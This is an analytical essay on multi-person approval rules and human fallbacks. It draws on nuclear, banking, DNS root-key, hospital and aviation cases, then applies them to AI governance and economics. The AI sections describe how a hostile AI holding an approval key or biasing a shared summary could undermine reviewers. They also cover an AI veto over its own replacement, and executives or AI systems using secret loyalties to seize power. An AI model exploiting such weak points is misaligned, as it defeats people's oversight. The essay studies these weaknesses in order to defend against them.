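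A violation occurs once someone has had the chance to tamper with a weapon while alone, even if they did nothing. Investigators therefore don't have to prove intent, and a unit can find its weak points before anyone exploits them. The same instruction also separates duties by barring the people who store and count the tamper-evident seals from installing them.

The two-person rule does not apply at the top of the chain of command. It protects against a rogue officer but not a rogue American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement.

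### Barings

Banks separate trading from record-keeping. Traders in the "front office" buy and sell, while the "back office" confirms each deal with the other party, records it and arranges payment. A trader who wants to hide a loss has to deceive the back office or find an accomplice there.

Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of the British bank Barings' futures business in Singapore, and he also ran its back office. His official job was to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carries little risk. Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese markets and hid the losses in secret accounts. The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million when the bank collapsed in late February 1995. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for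 Bank Supervisors* (1995), closing his positions raised the total to £927 million. The whole group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

Barings had several chances to stop Leeson. Chancellor Kenneth Clarke told Parliament that managers in London sent money to Singapore without independently checking what it was for (Hansard, 1995). They thought they were lending more than £300 million to clients, who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Internal auditors reviewed the Singapore business in August 1994 and recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but Barings didn't do it. The Reserve Bank of Australia suggests that Barings might have survived even if it had discovered his losses as late as the end of that year.

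Having a separate office check trades doesn't guarantee that it will catch fraud. The French bank Société Générale had a separate back office when it lost €4.9 billion in 2008 on trades by Jérôme Kerviel, who had worked on the control side before he became a trader. He entered fictitious deals and forged emails to support them. The bank's controls raised more than 70 alerts, but staff generally accepted his explanations.

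### The keys to the internet's address book

The domain name system turns a name, such as a hospital's web address, into the numerical address computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged the answer, and the chain of signatures leads back to one secret key at the "root" of the system.

The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the organisation that manages the root, sets out who can use the root's key-signing key (KSK). The key stays inside tamper-resistant hardware in guarded rooms. At least three of seven officers must insert their cards to activate it, and they must stay while it is active. All seven come from outside the three organisations that run the root. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on controlling the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) adds that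 each officer's deposit box needs both the officer's key and the ceremony administrator's key to open. The administrator can't enter the key room without a witness.

Another seven people hold shares of a backup secret, and any five of them can reconstruct it. In a simpler version that needs only two shares, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder has one point on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one holder knows nothing about the secret, but two holders can combine their points to find the line. When five shares are needed, the scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

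These ceremonies take place every three months, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), and follow a script. Even so, a jammed safe delayed one by several days in February 2020. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers from travelling, so some posted their deposit-box keys to staff and watched by video. IANA changed its policy that month to allow signatures further in advance, and the ceremony produced enough for nine months. Signing could continue because the work was predictable and could be done early.

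### How many approvals?

Suppose an action needs k approvals from a group of n people. Each holder has a probability c of being compromised, meaning that they would approve something they should refuse, and a probability u of being unavailable. If the holders are independent, the chance that enough of them are compromised to misuse the power is

P(misuse possible) = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

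where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. Legitimate action fails if more than n − k holders are unavailable, so its probability uses the same formula with u in place of c, summed from i = n − k + 1. With c = 0.05 and u = 0.10, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Enough holders compromised | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
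| 2 of 3 | 0.0073 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.009 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0038 | 0.0002 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.000006 | 0.026 |

Two-of-two makes misuse 20 times less likely than with a single holder, but it also blocks an action that everyone wants nearly one time in five. Three-of-five is better on both counts. The last two rows correspond to IANA's two groups, with three-of-seven used for routine ceremonies and five-of-seven for recovery after a disaster. Three-of-seven hardly ever fails for lack of people, while five-of-seven is much harder to abuse. Adding holders without requiring more approvals makes misuse easier, as the step from three-of-five to three-of-seven shows.

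The figures in the table assume that each signer's failure is independent of the others'. If there is also a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a forged briefing that convinces everybody, the figure for three-of-five rises from 0.0012 to about 0.011. Requiring all five signatures would barely reduce that figure.

### When a second check adds little

Hospitals have the most experience with ordinary double checks, in which two nurses verify a drug before giving it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* studied teams treating a child in a mock emergency. It found 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that the double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step containing the error together but did not recognise the mistake. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median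 of one of the seven items in the double check.

One reason is that many double checks aren't independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent verification from "primed" checks, in which the second nurse already knows the first one's answer. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse also make double-checking harder. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses in an Australian children's hospital and found that nearly all their double checks were primed. Double checks were associated with fewer errors when nurses chose to do them, but not when hospital policy required them.

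*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* says the same review found the practice ineffective. The first description seems fairer, because most of the studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

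Some evidence also supports two-person rules. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* cites an American randomised trial in which double-checked doses had a lower risk of error. In a 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues, pairs of nurses always noticed a wrong vial, while nurses working alone noticed it about half the time. The pairs caught a wrongly calculated dose only a third of the time, though they still did better than nurses working alone. So a second person may help most with errors that are easy to see.

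A second person may help even less when both are looking at the same computer. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues repeated their simulated flying task with crews of two. The crews missed events that the computer aid did not flag, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as people working alone. Training them about automation bias reduced only how often they followed wrong instructions. The researchers found much the same with professional pilots a year later. These results are compatible with the evidence that a second pilot notices a colleague's illness or mistakes, since two people may check each other quite well and still both fail to check the machine.

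The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites that redundancy can make a system less safe in three ways. Extra guards might fail for a shared reason, and any of them might be an insider who helps thieves. Each guard might also put in less effort because others are also guarding the site. Managers who feel protected might take bigger risks.

The second effect can outweigh the benefit of the extra person. If one reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, 10% get through. Two equally careful, independent reviewers would let through 1%. But if each relaxes and catches only 65%, then 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, get through, which is worse than having one careful reviewer. Something like this happened in August 2007, when an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. Several groups should have checked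 the missiles before take-off, but they skipped the check or did only part of it, and 36 hours passed before anyone noticed.

Sagan's insider problem is that an extra guard who can open the vault alone is a new danger. The problem applies less to approvals, because an extra person who must sign before the vault opens mostly makes it harder to open, though it still matters who that person is.

### The second person in the cockpit

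On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the European regulator, EASA, recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, which usually meant a flight attendant came in while one pilot used the toilet.

EASA relaxed the advice in 2016 and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa and its sister airlines, including Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017. They had found that the rule made the cockpit door open more often and stay open longer, which gave a hijacker more opportunities. It also gave cockpit access to many more people, whom airlines had not necessarily screened as thoroughly as pilots. European regulators put more effort into psychological assessment of new pilots and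 support for those in difficulty.

The attendant would also have failed the US Air Force's test for a second person. Someone who can't fly may not recognise a wrong autopilot setting in time, though an attendant could open the door for the captain. Crashes of this kind are too rare for accident records to show whether the rule did more good than harm.

### Which AI decisions should need several people?

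Writers on AI security propose requiring more than one person's approval to access a model's weights, start a large training run or change what a model may do. Restarts after a shutdown should require it too.

| Action | What one person could do alone | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or exporting weights | Steal the model, or run it without safeguards | Two people from different teams |
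| Starting a large training run | Build a system whose abilities or loyalties nobody else knows about | More approvals as the computing power rises |
| Widening a model's permissions | Give an agent money, passwords or access to its own monitoring | Two people for a short list of permissions |
| Restarting after a shutdown | Bring back a system before anyone has found the fault | Three of five, with some from outside the company |

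Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to its model weights. Companies could probably adopt the same rule for training runs and restarts without much trouble, because these, like the key ceremonies, are rare and can be planned.

A model's weights are harder to lock up than the root key because servers use them all day, while staff use the key for only a few hours every three months. Approval can therefore control who copies or alters the weights, but not each use. If the person who administers the approval software can switch it off alone, the company does not have a two-person rule. A tester could apply the Air Force's standard by looking for anyone who has the opportunity to act alone, whether or not anyone has done so.

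Permissions cause a different problem because requests are so frequent. If a company's agents request new permissions 400 times a day and each reviewer needs two minutes to check a request properly, two reviewers will need almost 27 hours a day between them, and they will start clicking "approve" without checking. It makes more sense to require a second approval only for permissions that could help a system escape control, such as creating new credentials, reaching outside networks or changing its own monitoring, and to let one person or a fixed limit handle the rest.

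### Two people with the same adviser

Suppose two people must approve each request to widen a model's access, and each would approve 5% of the harmful ones. If they judge independently, 0.25% of harmful requests get through. Now suppose both rely on a summary from the same AI system, which makes 4% of harmful requests look harmless. Both will approve those, so about 4.2% get through in total, only slightly less than the 5% that one person would approve without the summary.

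In practice, two people who rely on the same adviser provide little more protection than one. At least one of them should read the original request and talk to whoever made it, and both should record a decision before they hear the other's. An assistant from a different developer would help somewhat, although models from different companies share many of their mistakes. If the summary comes from the system that wants the permission, or from a copy of it, the two people have no independent information.

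An AI system could hold one of the keys. It would be available at night and could read every line of a long request, which no human holder will do. But the rule exists partly to guard against the AI system itself. In a two-of-two arrangement with one human and one AI holder, a hostile AI system needs only to corrupt or fool the human, so the chance of misuse returns to 0.05. If it holds one key in a three-of-five arrangement, it needs two of the four people, and the probability is about 0.014, twelve times as high as with five human holders. Giving two keys to copies of one model would increase the risk further.

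An AI key that could only block would not have this weakness, but it would give the system a veto. That might be harmless for routine data exports, but a veto over its own replacement would give the system the leverage that people are trying to keep for themselves. A better arrangement lets an AI system delay an action by objecting, lets people overrule the objection with an extra signature, and never counts the system's approval towards the number required.

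### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains one two-person rule. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification made by certain high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance, until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires them to be "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority, so an AI system cannot be one of the two.

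The requirement is weaker than it sounds. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are obvious uses of such systems. Under the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. Neither the requirement nor the preamble forbids both people from relying on the same software for their check. The rule is also among the high-risk duties postponed to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

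The article protects people from mistaken identity. It says nothing about weights, training runs or restarts.

### People who would use AI to seize power

Two-person rules may be more useful against people than against AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that once AI systems can replace soldiers and officials, one person might command an army that never refuses an order. A company executive might also have AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would behave normally in tests and later act for the executive.

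Requiring several approvals restores some of the need for other people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues suggest that different teams write a model's rules, turn them into training data and train the model, which would make it much harder for someone on one team to insert a hidden goal. Several people would review all the code. The company would also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several safe places, so that a later mismatch would reveal tampering. For groups of military robots, Davidson and colleagues propose that several people approve each order, with more approvals for larger changes of objective and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders.

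An AI system seeking control would need many of the same things as a person seeking it, including the weights, a lot of computing power and wider permissions, so the same approvals obstruct both. A comment under the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting a coup with AI would also make it much easier for the AI systems to take power for themselves, because the person attempting it has to trust them and can't easily use other people to control them.

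Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that two people could conspire, and that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. The danger is greatest if the leader appoints all the holders, because five executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive are not independent, whatever result the formula gives. IANA's solution of choosing holders from outside the organisation would also suit AI companies, although the outsiders would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad request. A company would then find it harder to remove the safeguard quietly, because the outsiders would notice that they were no longer being called.

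### What happens in an emergency

A rule that slows down misuse also slows down legitimate emergency action. Suppose five holders would answer an urgent call after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 120 minutes. If any three of them must approve, the action can go ahead after 20 minutes. If the rule names two particular people and one of them is the slowest, the action has to wait 120 minutes.

The Air Force permits exceptions to its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises don't count as emergencies. A similar exception for AI would be risky because an AI system or an ambitious official could exaggerate or cause an emergency to get past the rule. It would be safer to allow exceptions only for actions that reduce a system's power, such as disconnecting it or cancelling its passwords.

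Stopping a system should therefore take fewer approvals than starting it. With the earlier probabilities, if any one of five holders can order a stop, the chance that nobody is available is only 1 in 100,000. But there is a 23% chance that at least one holder is compromised and could stop the system for no good reason. Requiring two of the five to agree cuts that risk to 2.3%, and the chance that too few are available is still only 0.05%. A one-of-five rule would suit a research model that can stop without harming anyone. A two-of-five rule looks better for a system that runs a waterworks, unless the staff have a manual fallback ready. In that case a needless stop would do little harm, and one person could decide.

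One person should always be able to refuse an action without a second person's approval. The grid operator who doubts an AI system's proposal to black out a region has 12 minutes to decide, and finding a colleague to confirm the refusal would waste several of them.

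## What does it cost to keep an automated economy operable by people?

Waiting for a second person's approval takes time, and keeping that person available costs a salary. As machines get faster, the salary stays much the same but the same delay holds up more work, a difference that arguments about human control of AI often overlook. With a manual fallback, the organisation pays for staff, drills and spare equipment that it hopes not to need, but the service runs at full speed in the meantime. Requiring a person to act in every transaction limits how fast the service can go.

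### Two bills

| | Keeping a fallback | Putting a person in every transaction |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation buys | Standby staff, training, drills, spare parts, manual controls, a reserve contract with a second supplier | Reviewers' time |
| What it gives up | Some output during drills | Whatever the machine could have produced while it waited |
| What appears in its accounts | Nearly all of it | Only the wages |
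| Who pays | The operator first, then customers through prices, or taxpayers if the service is public | The operator, the customers who wait, and anyone whose own work depends on the result |

A utility might need about 250 people to staff 30 substations around the clock. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $25 million, or 1% of revenue for a utility that takes in $2.5 billion a year. The total would be the same whether the utility's AI made a thousand decisions a day or a million. But if AI let the utility halve its prices and it sold the same amount of electricity, the staff would cost 2% of revenue. Standby staff can offset some of the cost by doing other useful work, such as maintenance, between emergencies.

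Some measures add both expense and delay. A two-person rule, for example, requires an extra salary and slows the work. A second pilot is paid for the whole flight but doesn't slow the aircraft down, so the second pilot belongs with the fallbacks here.

### When people set the pace

Suppose a batch of insurance claims takes people 100 hours to process. AI then takes on the work that filled 95 of those hours, and people do the other 5 hours of work at their old pace. Even if the AI's part took no time, the batch would still take 5 hours, so output per hour can rise at most 20-fold. If the AI works 100 times faster than people did, its part takes 0.95 hours and the whole batch takes 5.95, so output per hour rises about 17-fold.

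In general,

gain = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the share of the original working time that people keep and s is how many times faster the rest runs. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding more processors to a computer.

| Speed of the AI's part | Gain if AI does everything | Gain if people keep 1% | Gain if people keep 5% | Output given up by keeping 5% |
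|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 31% |
| 100 times | 100 | 50 | 17 | 83% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 98% |

People do the same work in every row of the 5% column, but the lost output rises because a faster machine could have done more in the time it spends waiting for them. A firm that keeps the human share at 5% and replaces its AI with one ten times faster, going from 100 to 1,000, gets only 17% more output, whereas keeping the old AI and cutting the human share to 1% would triple its output. Each improvement in AI therefore gives firms more reason to cut the remaining human work.

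The firm can hire more reviewers to work on different batches in parallel. This raises total output but not output per hour of human work, so the firm removes part of the speed limit by paying more wages. Each batch still has to wait five hours. That delay hardly matters for insurance claims, but it matters a great deal for stopping an intruder who is already inside a network. Reviewers could also work faster from an AI's summary, but they would then depend on it.

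Five per cent is also a lot of human work if the aim is only to keep control of the decisions on which much else depends. If grid operators reserve one decision a month and spend half an hour on it, people hold up the system for less than 0.1% of the time, and the ceiling on the gain is above 1,400-fold. That half hour might fall during an emergency, when a delay matters far more than usual. Even so, reserving a few decisions is a very small burden compared with requiring a human signature on everything.

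### Weak links

Economists have recently been working on the same problem for whole economies. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy as a large set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. In simplified form, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Unlimited output of all the other tasks still leaves total output finite, because the scarcest task holds it back. Economists call such tasks weak links.

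Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily machines replace labour, which nearly always find values below 1. One survey of those studies supports an average of 0.3, while newer estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds on σ because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also point out that the share of income American businesses pay for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

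Their production function also shows how much the 20-fold limit in the insurance example depends on the fixed recipe. Suppose people are equally good at all tasks, the law reserves a share h of the tasks for them, everyone moves to those tasks, and machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else. Output then reaches h^(−1/(1−σ)) times its level when people did everything. With h at 5%, that is 20-fold if σ is zero, as in the insurance example, about 72-fold if σ is 0.3, and 400-fold if σ is 0.5. The limit rises with σ because the economy can make do with somewhat less of the human tasks. The simple calculation may therefore overstate how much output is lost by keeping people involved, but output still has a ceiling for any σ below 1.

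Jones and Tonetti also ask how much American productivity would have grown if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They find that 87% of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity would have risen by about 12% over those 73 years, but it actually more than doubled. This is roughly what a society would have lost by reserving for people every task they were doing in 1950, which is more drastic than anything proposed in the debate about human leverage. The draft is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks industry had automated each year, an approach Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

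They simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after the last weak links have been automated. Infinite income is an artefact of the equations. In such a model, preserving human leverage by reserving even a small set of tasks for people forever would prevent explosive growth.

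Several critics expect bottlenecks to matter less. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation to happen sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to the economists' view that weak links are serious constraints. A literature summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

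These disagreements are mostly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, but a law that reserves a task for people applies however capable machines become. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses when human labour survives in an economy with unlimited computing power. One sufficient condition is that some essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate, and a legal ban has the same effect. So if the critics are right about what AI could do, reserving tasks for people becomes more expensive because it means giving up more growth.

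### Why weak links make fallbacks worth more

Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its risks sooner, since damage to one link can be very costly. His example is someone who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system.

The same production function gives a rough estimate of this effect for an input that accounts for 2% of the economy's costs, about electricity's share in the United States, if σ is 0.3 and everything else stays constant.

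| Supply of the input | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +0.9% |
| Double | +0.7% |
| Half | −3.3% |
| One tenth | −51% |

Unlimited electricity would make the country less than 1% richer, but losing nine-tenths of its current supply would halve output. A fallback that kept half the supply going would avoid nearly all of that loss. This is a strong argument for degraded operation, since a utility may find it much cheaper to prepare to deliver half its normal volume by hand than all of it. These figures are only illustrative, because economists estimated σ over years and decades. People have fewer ways to adapt in the first hours of a blackout, so the losses would probably be larger.

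### Why a firm may refuse a fallback that society needs

Suppose a firm can keep a manual fallback for 1% of its revenue a year. Each year there is a 2% chance of a major failure that would cost the firm 30% of a year's revenue, and the fallback would prevent the whole loss. On average the fallback saves 2% of 30%, or 0.6% of revenue a year. That is less than the 1% it costs, so the firm decides not to keep it.

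A failure would also hurt the firm's customers and neighbours. If a water company's failure closes restaurants and fills hospitals, their losses might equal a further 90% of the company's annual revenue. The total loss is then 120% of annual revenue, and avoiding it is worth 2.4% a year on average. Society should want the fallback, because the benefit exceeds the cost by 1.4% of the firm's revenue a year.

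The firm would buy the fallback only if it put the yearly chance of failure above 3.3% (1 in 30). For society as a whole, the fallback is worth buying above 0.8% (1 in 120). A government that believes the true chance lies between the two has a reason to step in. It could require the fallback or pay the firm a subsidy of just over 0.4% of revenue, enough to change its decision. Making the firm liable for others' losses would work less well, because a firm that had just lost 30% of a year's revenue and owed others another 90% might go bankrupt and leave much of the damage unpaid.

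This calculation assumes that the fallback works. If it prevents only half of the losses, it is worth 1.2% a year and still just pays for itself. If it prevents less than about 42% of them, it costs more than it is worth, and a fallback that nobody has practised using might easily be that bad. Some firms would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure a house, but they would still have to survive competition from rivals that don't pay for a fallback.

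An AI failure that hit many firms at once would make the firm's own calculation an even less reliable guide for society. Tankers can come from the next town when one water company fails, but they would have nowhere to fill up if every company in the region ran on the same model and it failed. Each company's fallback would then be worth more to other people than in an ordinary breakdown.

### A second person on freight trains

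American freight trains had around five crew members in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. Some railroads have since gone down to one. A federal rule that took effect in June 2024 generally requires two crew members, but it exempts some smaller railroads and certain kinds of train. Any other railroad that wants to use one person has to show that this would be at least as safe.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) estimates the rule's cost at $6.6 million over ten years, discounted at 7% a year. Two-thirds of that is for alerters, devices that stop a train when its driver stops responding. Most of the rest is for writing operating rules, assessing risks, reporting to the government, and government administration. The cost table has no line for the second crew member's wages, so in effect the agency added up what railroads would spend to run trains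 lawfully with one person. It did not quantify the benefits because it lacked the data.

Railroads say the main cost of requiring two-person crews is the savings they forgo. According to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*, their trade group told the government that one-person crews would save $264.7 million over the first ten years, 40 times the official estimate of the rule's cost. The savings figure comes from a 2016 analysis by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, which predates the current rule. The railroads also said they would probably station mobile staff along some remote lines and keep two people on some trains with hazardous cargo, so the true savings depend on how many of the removed workers they would have to replace.

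Several railroads and two trade groups went to court, partly because the agency had left these savings out. They lost by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The Eleventh Circuit majority in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) treated the lost savings as speculative, since a railroad can still get them by proving that a one-person crew is as safe. The railroads argued that this standard was practically impossible to meet, but the majority found no support for that claim. It also gave little weight to cost estimates from 2016, when the agency proposed a stricter rule that would have banned one-person crews outright on some hazardous trains.

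The agency did estimate wages for that earlier proposal, at $8.7 million over ten years, or $2 million after exceptions. Estimates of the labour at stake therefore run from $2 million to $265 million. They don't describe quite the same rule, but much of the gap probably comes from different guesses about how many trains would have run with one person if the government had done nothing. Nobody can observe that number. Any estimate of what human control costs in an AI-run economy will have the same problem on a much larger scale, because it requires a comparison with an economy that has never existed.

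Even the number of railroads that currently run one-person trains is in dispute. The regulator had estimated that seven small railroads operated with one person in the locomotive, but the Association of American Railroads' *Understanding Freight Rail Crew Size* cites a trade group's count of 420. It also cites a letter in which the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that speaks for small firms, said the proposed rule's cost to them was "significantly understated". The regulator later exempted many existing one-person operations from the approval process.

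Critics also doubt that the cost brings any benefit. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person trains have run safely and that no substantial data show a need for a second person. The court accepted other evidence, including research on what conductors do and first-hand accounts of near misses. It also noted that serious accidents are too rare to wait for statistics.

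If the railroads' figure is right, two-person crews cost about $26 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million, so second crew members would have to save two lives a year to justify the expense. Preventing one disaster like Lac-Mégantic every 23 years would also be enough. In 2013, a crude-oil train left by its one-person crew ran away and exploded in that Canadian town, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster, so even the best-known example doesn't settle whether the rule is worth the money.

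The August ruling left the rule in force. The locomotive engineers' union BLET credited the Trump administration with defending the rule, although it dates from Joe Biden's presidency. Curley (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*, that railroad groups had asked all the court's judges to rehear the case.

### A second pilot

Estimates for airliners usually start with wages, which the train table leaves out. In notes to investors in 2017 and 2018, the Swiss bank UBS estimated that the aviation industry could save more than $35 billion a year by flying without pilots, and about $15 billion a year by flying with one. Airlines took in roughly $800 billion in 2018 and carried more than 4 billion passengers, so the second pilot cost just under 2% of revenue, or between $3 and $4 per passenger on each flight.

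These are estimates of what airlines might save if the technology worked and regulators allowed it. The pilots' union ALPA argued in a 2019 paper that the risks and challenges of single-pilot flying far outweigh the potential benefits. An airline that removed the second pilot would need a redesigned cockpit, and possibly staff on the ground and a secure data link to help a lone pilot in trouble. If these changes cost half as much as the pilots they replaced, the saving would fall to less than $2 per passenger.

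Airlines would save less from the more limited plan to let one pilot sleep during the cruise, because it applies only to long flights. Most passengers would probably agree to pay an extra $4 for a second pilot, but airlines compete on fares, and tickets don't list that cost separately.

### Cash as a backup

People with banknotes can still buy food when cards stop working, as many did in Spain and Portugal during the blackout of April 2025. Hardly anyone in Norway or Sweden needs cash on an ordinary day, and it accounts for only a few per cent of shop payments in Norway and roughly a tenth in Sweden. Both countries have nevertheless passed laws to keep it usable.

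Sweden and Norway put the cost of keeping cash usable on different businesses. Since 2021, Sweden has required its largest banks to provide enough places to withdraw cash that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from one. The banks therefore pay for machines and armoured vans. Norway strengthened the right to pay in cash in October 2024. Staffed shops there generally have to accept it for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner, so they pay to keep change, count the takings and guard against robbery. In both countries, customers presumably cover most of the cost through fees and prices.

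In a study published by the Swedish central bank in 2012, Björn Segendorf and Thomas Jansson estimated that consumer payments used up resources worth about 0.68% of Sweden's GDP in 2009. They added up the costs of banks, shops, consumers and others, but left out the fees these groups paid one another, because a fee paid by a shop is income for its bank. An estimate of the cost of a fallback should do the same. But their total includes card payments and comes from a year when Swedes used far more cash than they do now. The cost of keeping cash as a backup is a smaller number, the amount Sweden would save by closing down its cash system.

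Cost per payment is also a misleading measure for a backup, as cost per fire would be for a fire brigade. Suppose a national network of cash machines and vans costs 5 billion kronor a year however much people use it. With a billion cash payments a year, each costs 5 kronor. If people switch to cards and only 100 million cash payments remain, each costs 50 kronor. Cash then looks ten times as wasteful, although the country is paying the same amount for the same protection.

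Households carry a small part of the cost. If about 8 million Swedish adults each kept 1,000 kronor at home instead of earning 2% interest on it, they would each give up 20 kronor a year, or 160 million kronor in total. This is mostly a transfer to the central bank, which earns income on the assets that back the banknotes. People need to have the cash at home before an emergency, because cash machines also depend on electricity and a network.

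### What a figure for the whole economy would need

None of these cases can simply be scaled up to an economy in which AI does most of the work. Economic models of AI are a more natural place to look, but *GATE* (2025), which projects the effects of AI automation, leaves out rules that reserve tasks for people. Its description lists such rules, for example for lawyers and judges, as something a later version might include. The model also uses one constant for how well human and AI labour complement each other, though this probably differs between occupations and will change over time.

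Somebody who wanted to make the estimate would need at least these quantities:

| Quantity | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which services need a fallback, and at what level | Half the normal supply may be far cheaper to guarantee than all of it |
| The cost of standby staff, drills and equipment in each | This is the bill for idle capacity |
| The share of work that people must do in each transaction | This sets the speed limit |
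| How fast AI could do everything else | This determines how much output the limit gives up |
| How easily more of one service replaces another | This determines how far one slow service holds back the rest |
| How often AI services fail, and how many fail together | This is the risk that the fallback insures against |
| Losses to other people, and the share a fallback would prevent | These decide whether society should pay |

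Utilities and hospitals could measure the second row now by recording what their drills and standby staff cost. The fourth and sixth rows are much harder to measure because they concern systems that don't exist yet.

In a rough example, maintaining fallbacks costs far less than reserving work for people. If the services that need fallbacks make up a tenth of the economy and each spends 1% of its revenue on them, the total is 0.1% of output. Now suppose the law reserves for people 5% of the original work in every transaction in those same services, while AI makes the rest of the economy 100 times as productive. Those services would become only 17 times as productive. With σ at 0.3, total output would be about 27% lower than without the requirement if workers and machines could move freely into the slower services, and about 57% lower if none could move. A country would find it hard to keep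 such a requirement for long, but it would barely notice the cost of the fallbacks.

There is no record of past AI takeovers to use in the insurance calculation, but we can still work out how much fallbacks would have to reduce the risk to justify their cost. If they cost 0.1% of output a year and a takeover would mean losing the equivalent of 50 years' output, they pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a takeover by 1 in 50,000. Under almost any guess about the danger, fallbacks would meet that threshold if they reduced it by even a small fraction, but the calculation doesn't show whether they would.

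## Does competition remove deliberate inefficiency?

Fallbacks might cost a country only a tenth of a percent of its output, but a company that pays for one may have rivals that don't. Many writers on AI risk expect competition to remove human control bit by bit, without anybody deciding to give it up. Their argument goes like this:

1. Keeping people in control costs money or time.
2. At least one rival can do without it.
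3. Customers, investors or governments reward that rival for being cheaper or faster.
4. The reward is large and comes early, so the rival takes over the market before any failure shows why the control was there.

If a firm gains an advantage by dropping human controls over its AI, cautious competitors have to copy it or shrink, and the deliberate inefficiency disappears either way. A law can prevent this by stopping firms from dropping the controls. Few people dispute that such controls make firms less efficient, but the advantage of dropping them varies enormously from one measure to another.

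### Two investment firms

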